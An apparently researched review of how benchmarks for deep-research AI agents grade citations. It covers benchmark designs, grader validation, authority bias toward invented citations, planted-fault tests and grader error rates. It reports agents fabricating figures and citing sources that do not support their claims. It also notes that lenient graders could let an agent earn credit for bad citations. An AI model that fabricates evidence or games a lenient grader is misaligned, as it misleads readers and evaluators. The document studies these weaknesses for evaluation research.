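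Sharma and colleagues also tested a version in which partial satisfaction counts as none. This is stricter for good qualities but more lenient for faults, so the penalty for uncited statements disappears and the same report scores 5 ÷ 8, or 0.625. Still, this version agreed better with human graders, which is a reason to prefer it. Agreement was 0.72 to 0.76, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.53 to 0.57 when the grader could give partial credit.

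One of the benchmark's six categories is the use of references, which is meant to include whether references "actually support claims". But the scoring formula gives the grader only the question, the report and the criterion, so it can check whether a report cites a well-known paper in the right place, but not what the paper contains. The agents did better on reference criteria than on most others, and much better than on requirements that the question left unstated. Studies that opened the cited pages found many unsupported citations, so the good results on references are probably due to the grader's limited ability to detect them.

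Sharma and colleagues also say that Gemini's agent produces 111 citations with 81% accuracy. These figures match those in Du and colleagues, who give 111 as the number of supported citations, so the total would be higher.

### FINDER: the same grading with harder questions

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, rewrote the tasks in DeepResearchBench to make them more demanding. Seven specialists added requirements for length, scope and format, along with three to five checklist items per task. The result, called FINDER, uses both RACE and FACT, so its results show how each responds to harder questions:

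| Agent | Benchmark | RACE score | Citation accuracy | Effective citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | DeepResearchBench | 48.9 | 81.4% | 111.2 |
| | FINDER | 51.0 | 57.1% | 48.4 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | DeepResearchBench | 47.0 | 78.0% | 40.8 |
| | FINDER | 46.3 | 66.0% | 76.6 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | DeepResearchBench | 42.3 | 90.2% | 31.3 |
| | FINDER | 41.6 | 5.3% | 29.3 |

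RACE scores changed by about two points at most, while citation accuracy fell for all three agents. Zhang and colleagues attribute the stable RACE scores to the comparison of each report with a reference report from Gemini's agent. If harder questions lower the quality of both reports in the same proportion, the ratio between them stays the same. RACE also wouldn't have detected any decline in the citations, because its grader doesn't receive them.

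They attribute the fall in FACT results to the stricter requirements in the new questions. That is plausible for Gemini and OpenAI, though the companies may also have changed their products between the two tests. Perplexity's result looks like a measurement problem. At an accuracy of 5.3%, an agent would need about 560 claim-citation pairs per report to reach 29 effective citations. Averaging could explain some mismatch between the two numbers, but hardly one this large. It would be safer to disregard this row when judging how much citations got worse.

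FINDER also shows that a report can score well on other measures when its evidence is poor. Kimi K2, a model from Moonshot, had the second-highest RACE score, 48.3. In a separate analysis of failures, it had about 87 writing-stage failures per 100 reports, compared with 29 for Gemini's agent. These failures include poor structure and missing sections as well as invented content. The counts are derived from a transformed score that Zhang and colleagues publish.

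In one report, Kimi K2 wrote that the family fund of the investor Duan Yongping had earned an audited return of 30.2% a year from 2003 to 2023. Detailed records of a private investor's returns generally aren't public, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model probably made up the figure. To a grader without access to sources, an exact return over twenty years could easily look like thorough research. Such invented content was the most common type of failure in the study, at 19% of the total.

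The checklists didn't catch this problem either. The agent MiroFlow, working in English, passed 72% of its checklist items, more than any other system, but its citation accuracy was 23% and it averaged two effective citations per report.

### Other approaches in 2026

ScholarQA-CS2 gives citations much more weight. It has 100 test questions that real users asked about computer science, and Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, describe how it works. The score is the average of four measures:

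- answer recall: the share of necessary points that the report covers
- answer relevance: the share of paragraphs that address the question
- citation precision: the share of citations that fully or partly support their claims
- citation recall: the share of claims that their citations fully support

A report that answered the question perfectly but had no valid citations would score only 50 out of 100. Unlike FACT, citation recall also penalizes uncited claims.

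The grader judges support from excerpts that the research agent returns with its report, so an agent that misquoted a source could pass unless someone compared the excerpt with the original. If the agent returns only the title of a source, the grader can award half credit. A title can show that a source is relevant, but rarely that it supports a specific claim. For example, an agent might earn half credit for the false claim that a Taylor series is finite by citing the title of a calculus textbook.

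*DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, October 2026) moves further toward measuring coverage. It builds trees of related facts from Wikipedia and turns each relation into a rubric item, giving 44,102 items across 144 questions, or about 306 per question. It measures breadth across the main branches of a subject and depth along chains of related facts, then takes their geometric mean (the square root of their product). An agent with 80% breadth and 40% depth would score about 57%, which is close to the best result among the 16 agents tested. Each item has some evidence behind it, so the score doesn't depend only on how convincing a report sounds. But the score measures whether the report contains the right knowledge and doesn't take the report's own citations into account.

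CompareDR, whose grader looks up only some of the sources, is a compromise between these approaches.

| Scheme | What the grader has | Does it open cited pages? | Role of citation support in the main score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | The report and a reference, both without citations | No | None |
| FACT | Each statement and the text of the cited page | Yes | Separate from RACE |
| LiveResearchBench | The report alone, for the main average | Only in a separate test of three systems | None, though the presence and format of citations make up about 40% |
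| ResearchRubrics | The question, the report and one criterion | No | Some criteria concern references, but the grader can't check support |
| FINDER | The same as RACE and FACT, plus a checklist | Only for FACT | Separate from RACE |
| ScholarQA-CS2 | The report and excerpts supplied by the agent | No | Half |
| DRBench Pro | The report and rubric items built from Wikipedia | Not for the coverage score | None |
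| CompareDR | The report and the sources it chooses to look up | Sometimes | Part of a broader score for evidence |

No scheme in the table follows a claim from its citation to the supporting passage and then checks whether the source is reliable. In August 2026, *Autonomous Research Agents* came to the same conclusion about existing benchmarks.

### Does agreement with people show that a grader works?

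Researchers usually validate a grader by comparing its judgments with those of people. Du and colleagues asked three specialists per task to rate reports from four agents on 50 of the Chinese tasks. RACE ranked two reports in the same order as the specialists 71.3% of the time, slightly more often than the specialists agreed with each other (68.4%). The agents' average scores from RACE and from the specialists had a correlation of 0.995, but this was calculated from only four agents, and a simple prompt asking for a score from 0 to 10 reached 0.989.

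These results are reasonable evidence that RACE measures what readers notice in a report. They are not evidence about citations, because the specialists rated the same four qualities as RACE, plus overall performance. The specialists also had little time to check sources. They spent about an hour and a half on the four reports for each task, or about 22 minutes per report. An average Gemini report had roughly 137 claim-citation pairs by FACT's count, so they would have had to check about six per minute to cover them all.

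Du and colleagues therefore tested FACT separately, comparing the grader with human judgments of 100 statement-address pairs. The grader agreed with 96% of the human verdicts of "support" and 92% of the verdicts of "not support". The sample is small, but the people and the grader were doing the same task.

Agreement figures can also overstate how well a grader matches human judgment. Wang and colleagues report that human judgments on coverage matched at least one of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 in 100% of 72 cases. But each item has only two possible verdicts, so when the graders disagree, one of them must match the human. The figure can fall below 100% only if both graders make the same mistake. On presentation, the human preferred at least one of the two in 98.3% of cases, but GPT-5 alone in only 85%.

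For citation association, people confirmed 85.9% of 128 problems that the graders had flagged. This measures false alarms, but not how many uncited claims the graders missed. In later conference slides, Wang and colleagues also report 87.1% agreement for citation accuracy, which the graders assess by opening the cited pages.

Hwang and colleagues tested this method of validation. They asked five experts to rank reports from three systems at a time by overall preference, for 200 questions. The overall ScholarQA-CS2 score matched the experts' preference in 51.6% of pairs, and the experts agreed with each other in 55.0%. Ties were possible, so 50% is better than chance. The separate citation measures matched the experts' preference less often, in about 42% of pairs.

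Agreement with the experts also depends heavily on which systems are compared. The overall score matched the experts 83.7% of the time for the two most different systems, but only 43.4% for the two best. RACE's 71.3% therefore doesn't show that it is a better grader than ScholarQA-CS2, since Du and colleagues compared a different set of agents.

Experts may take citations into account when they choose the better report. In a smaller test with 20 questions, citation precision matched their overall preferences in 53.3% of pairs, while answer recall matched in only 25.0%. Hwang and colleagues suggest that experts pay attention to whether citations are valid even when making broad judgments. However, the experts had just checked citations in the same reports, which may have made them care more about citations. A system that writes better reports may also cite better, so citation precision can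 match overall preferences even if nobody has checked a source.

Hwang and colleagues recommend using overall preferences only to compare whole systems. To validate a single measure, they advise asking people to apply the same instructions as the grader. In their first attempt, this raised agreement on citation recall from 43.3% to 63.3%, but agreement on citation precision fell slightly, from 53.3% to 50.0%. The experts and the grader disagreed partly because the experts chose which claims to check, and often chose different ones from the grader.

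They then gave 15 researchers a total of 80 claims, with the same excerpts the grader had received. The researchers and the grader agreed on whether a claim had full support 69% of the time, and on whether each citation supported its claim 75% of the time. In 85% of the disagreements about full support, or about a quarter of all the claims, the grader had accepted a claim that the researcher rejected. Some claims were hard to interpret, and without the reports from one system, Elicit, agreement rose to 75% on full support and 81% on citations.

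Tests with planted citation errors can also reveal this leniency, and they don't depend on what people notice. A study of overall preferences would have missed it.

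## Do graders that cannot open the sources reward the look of a citation?

Some do, but not consistently. In a 2026 test with short answers, three graders often chose a false statement with an invented citation over a true one with no citation. In other tests, extra references either did not change the score or lowered it. There is more consistent evidence that these graders fail to penalize weak support. When researchers broke the connection between claims and sources but left the text looking normal, graders without the sources often did not lower the score.

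### The first tests with invented references

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines authority bias as the tendency to believe a statement because it seems to come from an authority, whatever the evidence. It credits Guiming Chen and colleagues (2024) with showing that invented citations could make language models worse at judging answers. According to *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024), the graders in Chen's study treated references as a sign of quality whether or not they were relevant.

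To measure the bias, Ye and colleagues took 150 questions, each with a better and a worse answer, and had the grader choose between them. A language model then gave the worse answer an invented reference, and the grader chose again. In one of the paper's illustrations, the false statement that 3.11 is greater than 3.8 cites page 143 of a made-up textbook on computational mathematics. The reference adds no evidence, so a grader that switches to the false statement has responded only to the appearance of a citation.

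This design has some weaknesses. As Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, point out, the better answer always came first in Ye and colleagues' data. A grader that favours whichever answer comes first would keep choosing the better one and seem immune to the citation. Graders also sometimes change their verdict when they see exactly the same pair again, so Lukassen and colleagues subtract that background rate:

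- bias = share of verdicts that change after the citation appears − share that change on a plain repeat

If a grader changes 18% of its verdicts after the citation appears and 6% when it simply repeats the grading, the citation accounts for the difference of 12 percentage points.

Putting a reference in the worse answer can show that a grader rewards citations, but not that it penalizes them, because a grader that penalizes them would still choose the better answer. To detect a penalty, researchers have to put the reference in the better answer.

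Results from 2024 may not apply to newer graders. Earlier models were known for changing their verdicts when two answers swapped places, but the five 2026 language models that Lukassen and colleagues tested rarely did.

### When extra references lowered the score

Feuer and colleagues asked whether a developer could exploit authority bias to raise a model's score. They used Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of 500 chat questions on which a grader compares each answer with one from a fixed baseline model. GPT-4o-mini graded answers from a small Llama model.

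They tried two tricks. In the first, they sorted the questions into 11 subjects, such as web development, collected genuine references on each subject, and added them to the end of every answer. These references fitted the general subject but not always the answer. In the second, they found five to seven references related to GPT-4's answer to each question and spread them through the Llama model's text in a formal academic style.

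Both tricks lowered the score, by 49% with the general lists and 48% with the tailored references, so a score of 40 would have dropped to about 20. The reasons GPT-4o-mini gave for the lower mark often included "unnecessary" citations.

In the paper's main experiment, which used another model's answers, changing one important fact in each answer lowered the score by 13%, while a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. The comparison is rough because the answers differ, but GPT-4o-mini seems to have penalized unwanted references more than factual errors. It responded strongly to form, but in the opposite direction from authority bias.

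This result doesn't necessarily conflict with the earlier findings. Most people who ask a chatbot for help with code don't want a bibliography, so a grader can reasonably treat one as padding, but a research report is supposed to have citations. Feuer and colleagues also used real references, many of them only loosely connected to the text, whereas an invented reference can be written to fit its claim perfectly. They conclude that authority bias may still be exploitable, but only with more precision.

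### False answers with invented citations

*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested citations that fit their claims. It used 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a collection built around common misconceptions. Each question had a true and a false answer. A language model rewrote the false answer with invented citations and scholarly jargon, and the true answer in plain or casual language.

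One question is what happens if you leave your phone charging past 100%. The true answer is that nothing in particular happens, and the false one is that "Sokolov et al." documented in a 2021 paper that phones die. The grader had to choose the correct answer and was instructed to focus on factual correctness and avoid bias.

The table gives the share of pairs in which each grader chose the true answer. The middle column comes from a separate test by Yin and colleagues, in which the false answers sounded certain but had no citations, and the true answers sounded unsure.

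| Grader | Invented citations | Confident wording | Invented citations, after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 99.0% | 90.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 92.4% | 82.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 92.8% | 74.8% |

A grader that guessed would be right half the time, so Gemma did no better than guessing when the false answers had citations.

The study has no version with neutral wording on both sides, so it can't show directly how much of the error came from the citations. The test of confident wording provides indirect evidence. It used questions from the same collection and also made the true answers less impressive, yet the graders chose correctly at least 92% of the time, so ignorance of the facts and the weaker wording of the true answers can't explain most of the errors in the citation test. Accuracy was lower in the citation test by about 20 points for Claude Opus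 4.6 and gpt-oss-120b, and by 42 for Gemma.

Some of that difference may not be authority bias, because a citation can change what a sentence claims. One question is what link Andrew Wakefield's *Lancet* paper on autism confirmed. The false answer is that Wakefield documented a link between vaccination and autism in a 1998 paper. That fairly describes what the paper claimed, although the paper was fraudulent and the journal later retracted it. The true answer is that there is no link, but it ends with "not totally sure though". Yin and colleagues checked 50 of the rewritten examples by hand and concluded that their content had been preserved, so such cases are probably a minority.

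When Yin and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to review its own verdicts for authority bias, it typically identified the citation as invented and the claim as false. It still judged the verdict unbiased, on the grounds that the false answer was relevant to the question. The review corrected only 28 of the model's 106 mistakes.

Warning the grader about authority bias before it chose corrected 62 of the 106. But the warning also included an instruction to ignore whether an answer had references, which makes sense for trivia questions but not for research reports, where a missing citation is a fault.

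The study is direct evidence that these three graders reward the appearance of support, at least when they compare short answers and only one has a citation. Two research reports would usually each have dozens of citations, so the contrast between them would be smaller.

In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) separately varied whether a claim was true or false and whether its citation was real or invented. Across seven models, adding either kind of citation increased the rate of hallucination (false or unfounded output). Journal prestige and author names made almost no difference.

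The effect was largest, at 3 to 22 percentage points, when an invented citation accompanied a true claim. Perhaps the citation made some models doubt a claim they would otherwise have accepted, since models that simply trusted anything with a reference should have had little trouble with true claims. The study is only indirect evidence here because it didn't test graders of research reports.

### Do graders prefer more citations?

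In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) studied scientific questions whose answers already had citations. They used 12,249 comparisons from SciArena, in which 102 researchers chose between answers from 23 models. Another 169 came from ResearchQA, in which 31 PhD-level annotators chose between answers from GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Four open-weight models (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 30B and Skywork-Critic 70B) then graded each of the same pairs in both orders. Only Skywork-Critic had been trained specifically to judge answers. The people could open the cited sources, but the models had only the question and the two answers. The models were instructed to consider relevance, accuracy, clarity and the appropriate use of citations.

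Long answers tend to have more citations, so a simple comparison would confuse the effect of length with the effect of citations. Hou and colleagues separated them with a regression, which estimates how much each feature matters when the others stay the same:

- log-odds that answer A wins = sum of (weight × difference between A and B in each feature) + adjustments for the models that wrote the answers, the subject and the type of question

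If the probability that A wins is p, the log-odds are the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p). The features were the number of citations, the variety of sources, their age, the length of the answer, and how much of its content the other answer lacked. Variety is a measure called entropy:

- variety = −sum of (p × log₂ p) over all sources, where p is the share of the answer's citations that go to each source

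Suppose two answers each make eight citations to four sources. The first cites each source twice, so its variety is 2. The second cites one source five times and the other three once each, so its variety is about 1.55.

The table shows how many percentage points an answer's chance of winning in SciArena changes when its lead in each feature grows by one standard deviation. Figures in parentheses are too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

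| Who chose | Variety of sources | Number of citations | Length | Distinct content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | +1.8 | −3.5 | (−1.2) | +4.2 |
| Llama | +7.5 | −2.1 | +10.1 | +11.3 |
| Gemma | +5.2 | (+1.4) | +11.1 | +13.5 |
| Qwen | +6.2 | (−0.4) | +9.4 | +18.0 |
| Skywork | +7.0 | −12.8 | (0.0) | +9.2 |

All four models favoured a variety of sources more than people did, but none clearly favoured a larger number of citations, and Llama and Skywork preferred fewer. An agent that cited the same few sources more often would gain nothing with these graders. Citing new sources raises both the variety of sources and the number of citations, and with Skywork these two effects would work against each other.

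Length mattered more than the number of citations for Llama, Gemma and Qwen. In a separate check by Hou and colleagues, telling the graders to ignore length changed at most about 3% of their decisions.

Both answers in a SciArena pair used the same retrieved documents, so the preference for variety may reflect better use of the evidence rather than appearance. The regression controls for how much the content differs, but not for how good it is. Hou and colleagues stress that these are correlations. They add that a grader trained on such data can learn to rely on a feature even if it didn't cause the original preferences.

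Models valued variety more than people did only on SciArena. On ResearchQA, people favoured variety by 11.7 points, more than any model did, and of the models only Llama (7.8) and Gemma (8.8) showed a clear effect. No model there clearly preferred more or fewer citations.

Some answers in ResearchQA also had numbered citations with no entry in the reference list, or entries that were never cited in the text. A grader could find these mismatches without opening any source. People were 10.1 points less likely to choose an answer for each one-standard-deviation increase in how many more mismatches it had than the competing answer. The estimates for the four models ranged from −2.3 to +1.2, with none clearly different from zero, and their margins of error rule out a penalty as large as 10 points. So lack of access to the sources is not the only reason graders overlook bad citations.

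### Damaged reference lists

Hou and colleagues tested cause and effect by damaging the reference list of one randomly chosen answer in each ResearchQA pair. They left the answer's text and numbered citations unchanged, then measured how much less often each model preferred that answer.

Three kinds of damage lowered preference by 6 to 20 points: shuffling the words in each title, replacing each year with a future one, and replacing each year with a random wrong one from the past. The fourth, shuffling the web addresses within the list so that they no longer matched the titles, lowered preference by only 2 to 4 points, and the effect was clear only for Gemma and Skywork.

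The models therefore seem to respond more to how a reference reads than to whether its link leads to the right paper. A shuffled title is visibly wrong, whereas a reader has to follow a misplaced link to discover that it leads to the wrong paper. The models were also more likely to prefer an answer when its titles were intact, even though its text, citation numbers and links were the same, which is some evidence that they reward appearance.

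However, misplaced addresses are fairly mild damage. Each citation number still leads to the right title, so a reader can find the source by searching for it. Some addresses are only strings of numbers, and a grader without web access can't tell which paper they belong to. A stronger test of support would swap whole entries, so that each number led to a real paper on the subject that didn't support the claim.

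The results for the years are harder to explain, because all four graders penalized wrong past dates more than future dates, by 2.7 to 9.2 points. Graders that judge by appearance should do the opposite, since a future date is an obvious mistake and a wrong past date can look normal. If the graders had matched the papers to publication dates learned in training, they should have penalized both.

Perhaps the models favour recent work. Random past years would make a reference list look old, while future years would make it look new. On SciArena, the age of the sources had no clear effect, but about 80% of the citations there were to work published after 2019, so the answers' sources may not have differed enough in age to show one. The models may also have lacked information about the current year, and so not treated the later dates as impossible.

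Hou and colleagues say they leave age out of their ResearchQA regression because the citations in that collection have no dates. It is unclear how this fits with an experiment that replaces the years. To separate the explanations, researchers could replace each year with a wrong but equally recent one and compare the effect with that of a harmless change, such as a different date format.

Whatever the explanation, the reference list strongly influenced these graders. When a model had preferred the same answer in both presentation orders, shuffling the reference titles changed its choice in at least one order 36% to 46% of the time. Replacing the publication years with random past years did so 37% to 67% of the time.

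### Planted faults in full reports

Of these studies, only *Time to REFLECT* tested graders on the reports of research agents. It uses 472 pairs, each made up of an original and a copy with one planted fault. The fault is in the agent's reasoning in 140 pairs, its tool use in 132, and the final report in 200. Bad citations are one of seven kinds of report fault and account for 26 pairs. The other kinds include missing content and poor grammar.

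The Yale and IBM researchers tested 14 models. When the models graded a whole report or search record at once, the best accuracy was 45.7% for reasoning, by gpt-oss-120b, and 54.5% for tool use and 47.5% for reports, both by GPT-5.3-Codex.

These figures look no better than guessing partly because a tie counts as a miss. The graders give whole-number marks for several qualities and average them, which easily produces ties. For example, if a grader scores the original higher in 45 of 100 pairs, the faulty copy higher in 15, and both the same in 40, its accuracy is 45%, even though it favoured the original three times as often as the copy.

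A grader can therefore have an accuracy below 50% without preferring the faulty version. In many cases it probably didn't notice the fault, or noticed it but didn't change the score. Qwen3-32B is the extreme case, with an accuracy of 0% on the 140 reasoning pairs. If it had given different scores at random, it would have been right about half the time, so it must have given both versions the same score in almost every pair. The paper doesn't report ties separately, so we can't tell how often the other graders preferred the faulty version.

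One of the citation faults is in a report about the Black-Litterman model, a method for choosing investments that combines market data with the investor's own views. The original cites source 6 for the assumption that the market portfolio is optimal, and source 7 for how the model calculates expected returns. The faulty copy swaps the two numbers, so each sentence cites the wrong source, but the copy reads as well as the original and uses the same sources.

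A grader can detect this swap only if it knows what the sources contain. The paper prints the instructions for grading search records but not those for grading reports, so it isn't clear what the graders received. Some of the reports come from DeepResearchBench, which has no search records for them, so the graders of those reports probably had little more than the titles and addresses in the reference list. A title might reveal the swap, but often it wouldn't. The grader then fails because it lacks evidence, and benchmark graders that never open the sources have the same problem.

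Access to the retrieved text may not be enough for graders to catch mismatched claims. On search records, the best grader detected only 51.9% of faults where a claim did not match the retrieved material.

If the graders valued form over substance, they should have noticed problems with language more easily than problems with evidence. The results for five of the stronger models don't show this:

| Grader | Evidence faults | Language faults | All report faults |
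|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 51.8% | 43.3% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 44.6% | 43.3% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.7% | 36.7% | 38.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37.3% | 26.7% | 35.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.1% | 23.3% | 32.5% |

The evidence faults include invented facts and missing evidence as well as bad citations. Only 30 pairs have language faults, so small differences mean little, but the graders clearly missed many faults of both kinds. One language fault was a single wrong verb ending ("admit" instead of "admits").

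One small fault in a long report arguably shouldn't change the score much. A human expert who marks reports from 1 to 5 might also give the report a 4 with or without the fault. But if no single bad citation lowers the mark, an agent has little reason to avoid any one of them. *Time to REFLECT* plants one fault at a time, so it can't show whether fifty faults would change a grader's score.

Grading a report in pieces made its faults easier to detect. With a rubric, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 38.0% on whole reports to 55.3% on pieces, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 32.5% to 56.9%. The rubric was important to this gain. When Gemini gave each piece a single overall mark instead, its accuracy was only 23.2%.

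The gain may be smaller in practice. The researchers knew which piece contained the fault, and they attribute the improvement to making that piece directly visible. A grader of a new report would have to mark every piece, and random variation in the other marks could hide the difference. Splitting up the report also gives the grader no new information about the sources, so it can't help much with swapped citations.

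The researchers also tested best-of-N selection, in which the grader had to score the original above all of its four to seven faulty versions. Accuracy was lower than with single pairs, though it fell less for reports than for search records.

### Which fault does each study support?

The studies tested different graders and mostly different faults:

| Study | Graders | Do better-looking citations raise the score? | Does weaker support lower the score? |
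|---|---|---|---|
| Feuer and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | No, extra references lowered it | Not tested for citations |
| Yin and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b, Gemma 4 26B | Yes, in short answers | Not tested |
| Hou and colleagues | Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, Qwen3, Skywork-Critic | Intact references helped, but a larger number did not | Slightly, when links led to the wrong papers |
| *Time to REFLECT* | 14 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 | Not tested | Often not |

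None of these experiments added relevant but unsupportive citations to a full research report to see whether its score rose. The most direct test of whether graders reward plausible citations would compare three versions of the same report: one without citations, one whose citations are on topic but don't support the claims, and one whose citations do. A grader rewards appearance if it scores the second version above the first, and fails to penalize the lack of support if it scores the second and third equally.

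Until someone runs that test, the existing results apply to some benchmarks better than others. The graders in *ResearchRubrics* receive the report with its citations, so they could have both faults. RACE's grader doesn't see reference lists, so it avoids the effects that Hou and colleagues found. But an invented source named within a sentence, like "Sokolov et al.", could still affect its scores.

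## How accurate are graders when they are given the cited page?

Graders that receive the cited page catch most claims that the page doesn't support, but they also reject many that it does. In a test of eight language models by researchers at PwC, the graders accepted 2% to 14% of unsupported claims and rejected 18% to 47% of supported ones. Errors of this size can change a published failure rate by 20 percentage points or more. Error rates also vary with the grader and the material, so we can't safely use those from one test to correct the results of another.

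### Errors before the verdict

An automatic checker extracts claim-citation pairs from the report, fetches each cited page, cuts the text to a manageable length, and has a grader judge whether the text supports the claim. A mistake in any of the first three steps can make a good citation look unsupported, because graders usually have instructions to fail a claim when the evidence is missing.

In the first step, the parser that Onweller and colleagues use can link a citation to earlier sentences it wasn't meant to support. Suppose a paragraph has four sentences and one citation at the end, and only the last sentence comes from the source. The parser pairs each sentence with the citation, and three of the four pairs fail, so the paragraph's support rate is 25% even though its only citation is correct. A parser that checked only the last sentence would link the citation to too few sentences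 whenever the writer meant the source to cover the whole paragraph.

Extracting text from PDFs also causes errors. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) describes an automatic check of 5,514 citations in survey papers about AI. The program failed to verify 939 of them (17%), but 78.5% of these failures looked like errors in reading the reference. Only 5.1% of the failures, about 48 citations, looked like references to works that don't exist. Reports from research agents are usually cleaner text, so extraction probably causes fewer errors in them.

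In the second step, the program may receive something other than the page a reader would see. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026), one site returned a message asking the visitor to enable JavaScript, and the Federal Register, which publishes US government rules, returned a notice that it restricts automated access because of heavy scraping. A grader that receives such a notice instead of a federal rule will find no support for the claim, even if the citation is accurate.

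A paywall has a similar effect. Onweller and colleagues' published procedure runs all three checks on every pair, even if the link has failed, so a blocked page probably lowers the relevance and support scores too. This can't explain most of the failures they found, since at least 94% of the commercial models' links worked. A website may also update a figure after the agent has read it, in which case the grader compares the claim with the new figure. Saving a copy of each page when the agent reads it would avoid this problem.

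The third step is cutting the page's text to a maximum length. Onweller and colleagues state their limit of 5,000 characters, or about 800 words, only for the relevance check, but their pseudocode passes the same stored text to the support check, so the limit may have applied there too. The opening of a page usually reveals its subject, but the passage that supports a claim may come later, so a cut would leave relevance scores high and lower support scores, as they found.

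Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, warn that giving a grader only the start of a passage raises the apparent rate of unsupported citations severalfold. Their program moves a 600-character window along the passage, 300 characters at a time, and accepts the claim if any window supports it. This finds evidence anywhere in the text, but a claim that combines facts from distant paragraphs could fail in every window. Longer passages also give the grader more chances to accept a claim by mistake.

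### Eight graders and 19 kinds of planted error

The PwC benchmark, which Leung and colleagues published in July 2026, mainly tests the fourth step, the verdict. They began with cited overviews of 25 topics, including black holes and sourdough baking, and altered about 60% of the claims. The 19 kinds of alteration included wrong dates, reversed causes, understated numbers and links to real pages on the wrong subject. The claim about the finite Taylor series was one of those they altered.

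The finished document contained 624 claim-citation pairs. Six language models labelled each pair for relevance and support. A human reviewer then checked all 1,248 labels and settled the 378 on which the models had disagreed. By these labels, 115 of the pairs (18.4%) had support.

Eight graders then judged every pair. Three measures describe their errors on support:

- false acceptance rate = unsupported pairs that the grader passed ÷ all unsupported pairs
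- false rejection rate = supported pairs that the grader failed ÷ all supported pairs
- F1 = 2 × supported pairs passed ÷ (2 × supported pairs passed + false acceptances + false rejections)

The last line uses the numbers of false acceptances and rejections, not their rates. A perfect grader has an F1 of 1. Leung and colleagues publish F1 and another agreement score, Cohen's kappa, for each grader. Given the 115 supported and 509 unsupported pairs, those two scores are enough to work out the rates in this table:

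| Grader | F1 | False acceptance | False rejection | Pairs passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.67 | 14% | 18% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.72 | 10% | 19% | 23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.71 | 10% | 20% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.75 | 3% | 32% | 15% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.71 | 5% | 33% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.73 | 3% | 37% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.67 | 2% | 45% | 12% |
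| gpt-oss-120b | 0.65 | 2% | 47% | 12% |

F1 does not show which kind of error a grader makes more often. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro both score 0.67, but GPT-5.4-mini made 71 false acceptances and 21 false rejections, while Gemini 3.1 Pro made 10 false acceptances and 52 false rejections. An agent trained against GPT-5.4-mini would more often receive credit for bad citations, while one trained against Gemini 3.1 Pro would often lose credit for good ones.

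Taken together, the graders caught most of the planted errors, rejecting about 86% of the subtlest alterations, such as half-truths and wrong attributions, and nearly 100% of claims that stated the opposite of the truth. Leung and colleagues conclude that developers should worry more about strictness than about missed fabrications. That fits the rates for all eight graders, but on this document, the three most lenient graders made more false acceptances than false rejections because unsupported pairs outnumbered supported ones by more than four to one.

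More expensive graders weren't reliably more accurate. The most expensive cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest, yet there were no statistically significant differences among the eight graders' F1 scores for support. Relevance scores ranged more widely, from 0.70 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.91 for GPT-5-mini. Here too, all eight graders were stricter than the labels, passing 43% to 72% of pairs, compared with 79% under the labels.

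These figures come from one document, which Leung and colleagues wrote to be difficult. With only 115 supported pairs, each false rejection rate is uncertain by about 7 to 9 points in either direction. Real reports contain fewer deliberate traps and probably more claims that slightly overstate what a source says.

GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6 got the highest F1 scores on relevance and support respectively, but both graders had also helped to make the labels. When Leung and colleagues scored only the disputed pairs that the human reviewer had settled, Claude Opus 4.6's score on support fell from 0.75 to 0.67, and GPT-5.4-mini's rose from 0.67 to 0.78. The ranking is therefore unreliable. The evidence that graders are strict is firmer, because the six that took no part in the labelling also rejected 18% to 47% of supported claims.

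The labels may also contain errors from the earlier steps. If about 40% of the claims were unaltered but only 18% of the pairs had support, more than half of the unaltered pairs probably lacked support. The original overviews may have cited their sources badly, the parser may have applied citations to too many sentences, or the program may have fetched incomplete pages. The labelling models used the same checking pipeline as the graders, so an incomplete page could have led both to the same error, which the benchmark would then count as a correct verdict.

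Some apparent false rejections may also be correct. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) examined cases where graders flagged an error in an answer that avoided a known false claim. When people reviewed 25 of these apparent false alarms, they found that the grader had caught a different error in 22 and that the label was wrong in two. The remaining case was unclear. People reviewed every label in the PwC benchmark, which reduces the risk of counting correct rejections as mistakes, but they started from the verdicts of six models and could have missed errors that all six missed.

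### Correcting a published rate

If we know how often a grader makes each kind of error, we can estimate the true support rate from the observed one. The observed rate has two parts, the supported citations that the grader passes and the unsupported ones that it passes by mistake:

- observed rate = true rate × (1 − false rejection) + (1 − true rate) × false acceptance

Solving for the true rate gives:

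- true rate = (observed rate − false acceptance) ÷ (1 − false rejection − false acceptance)

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper, and use it to estimate how common a disease is from imperfect test results. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models that grade other models, estimating the two error rates from a human-labeled sample.

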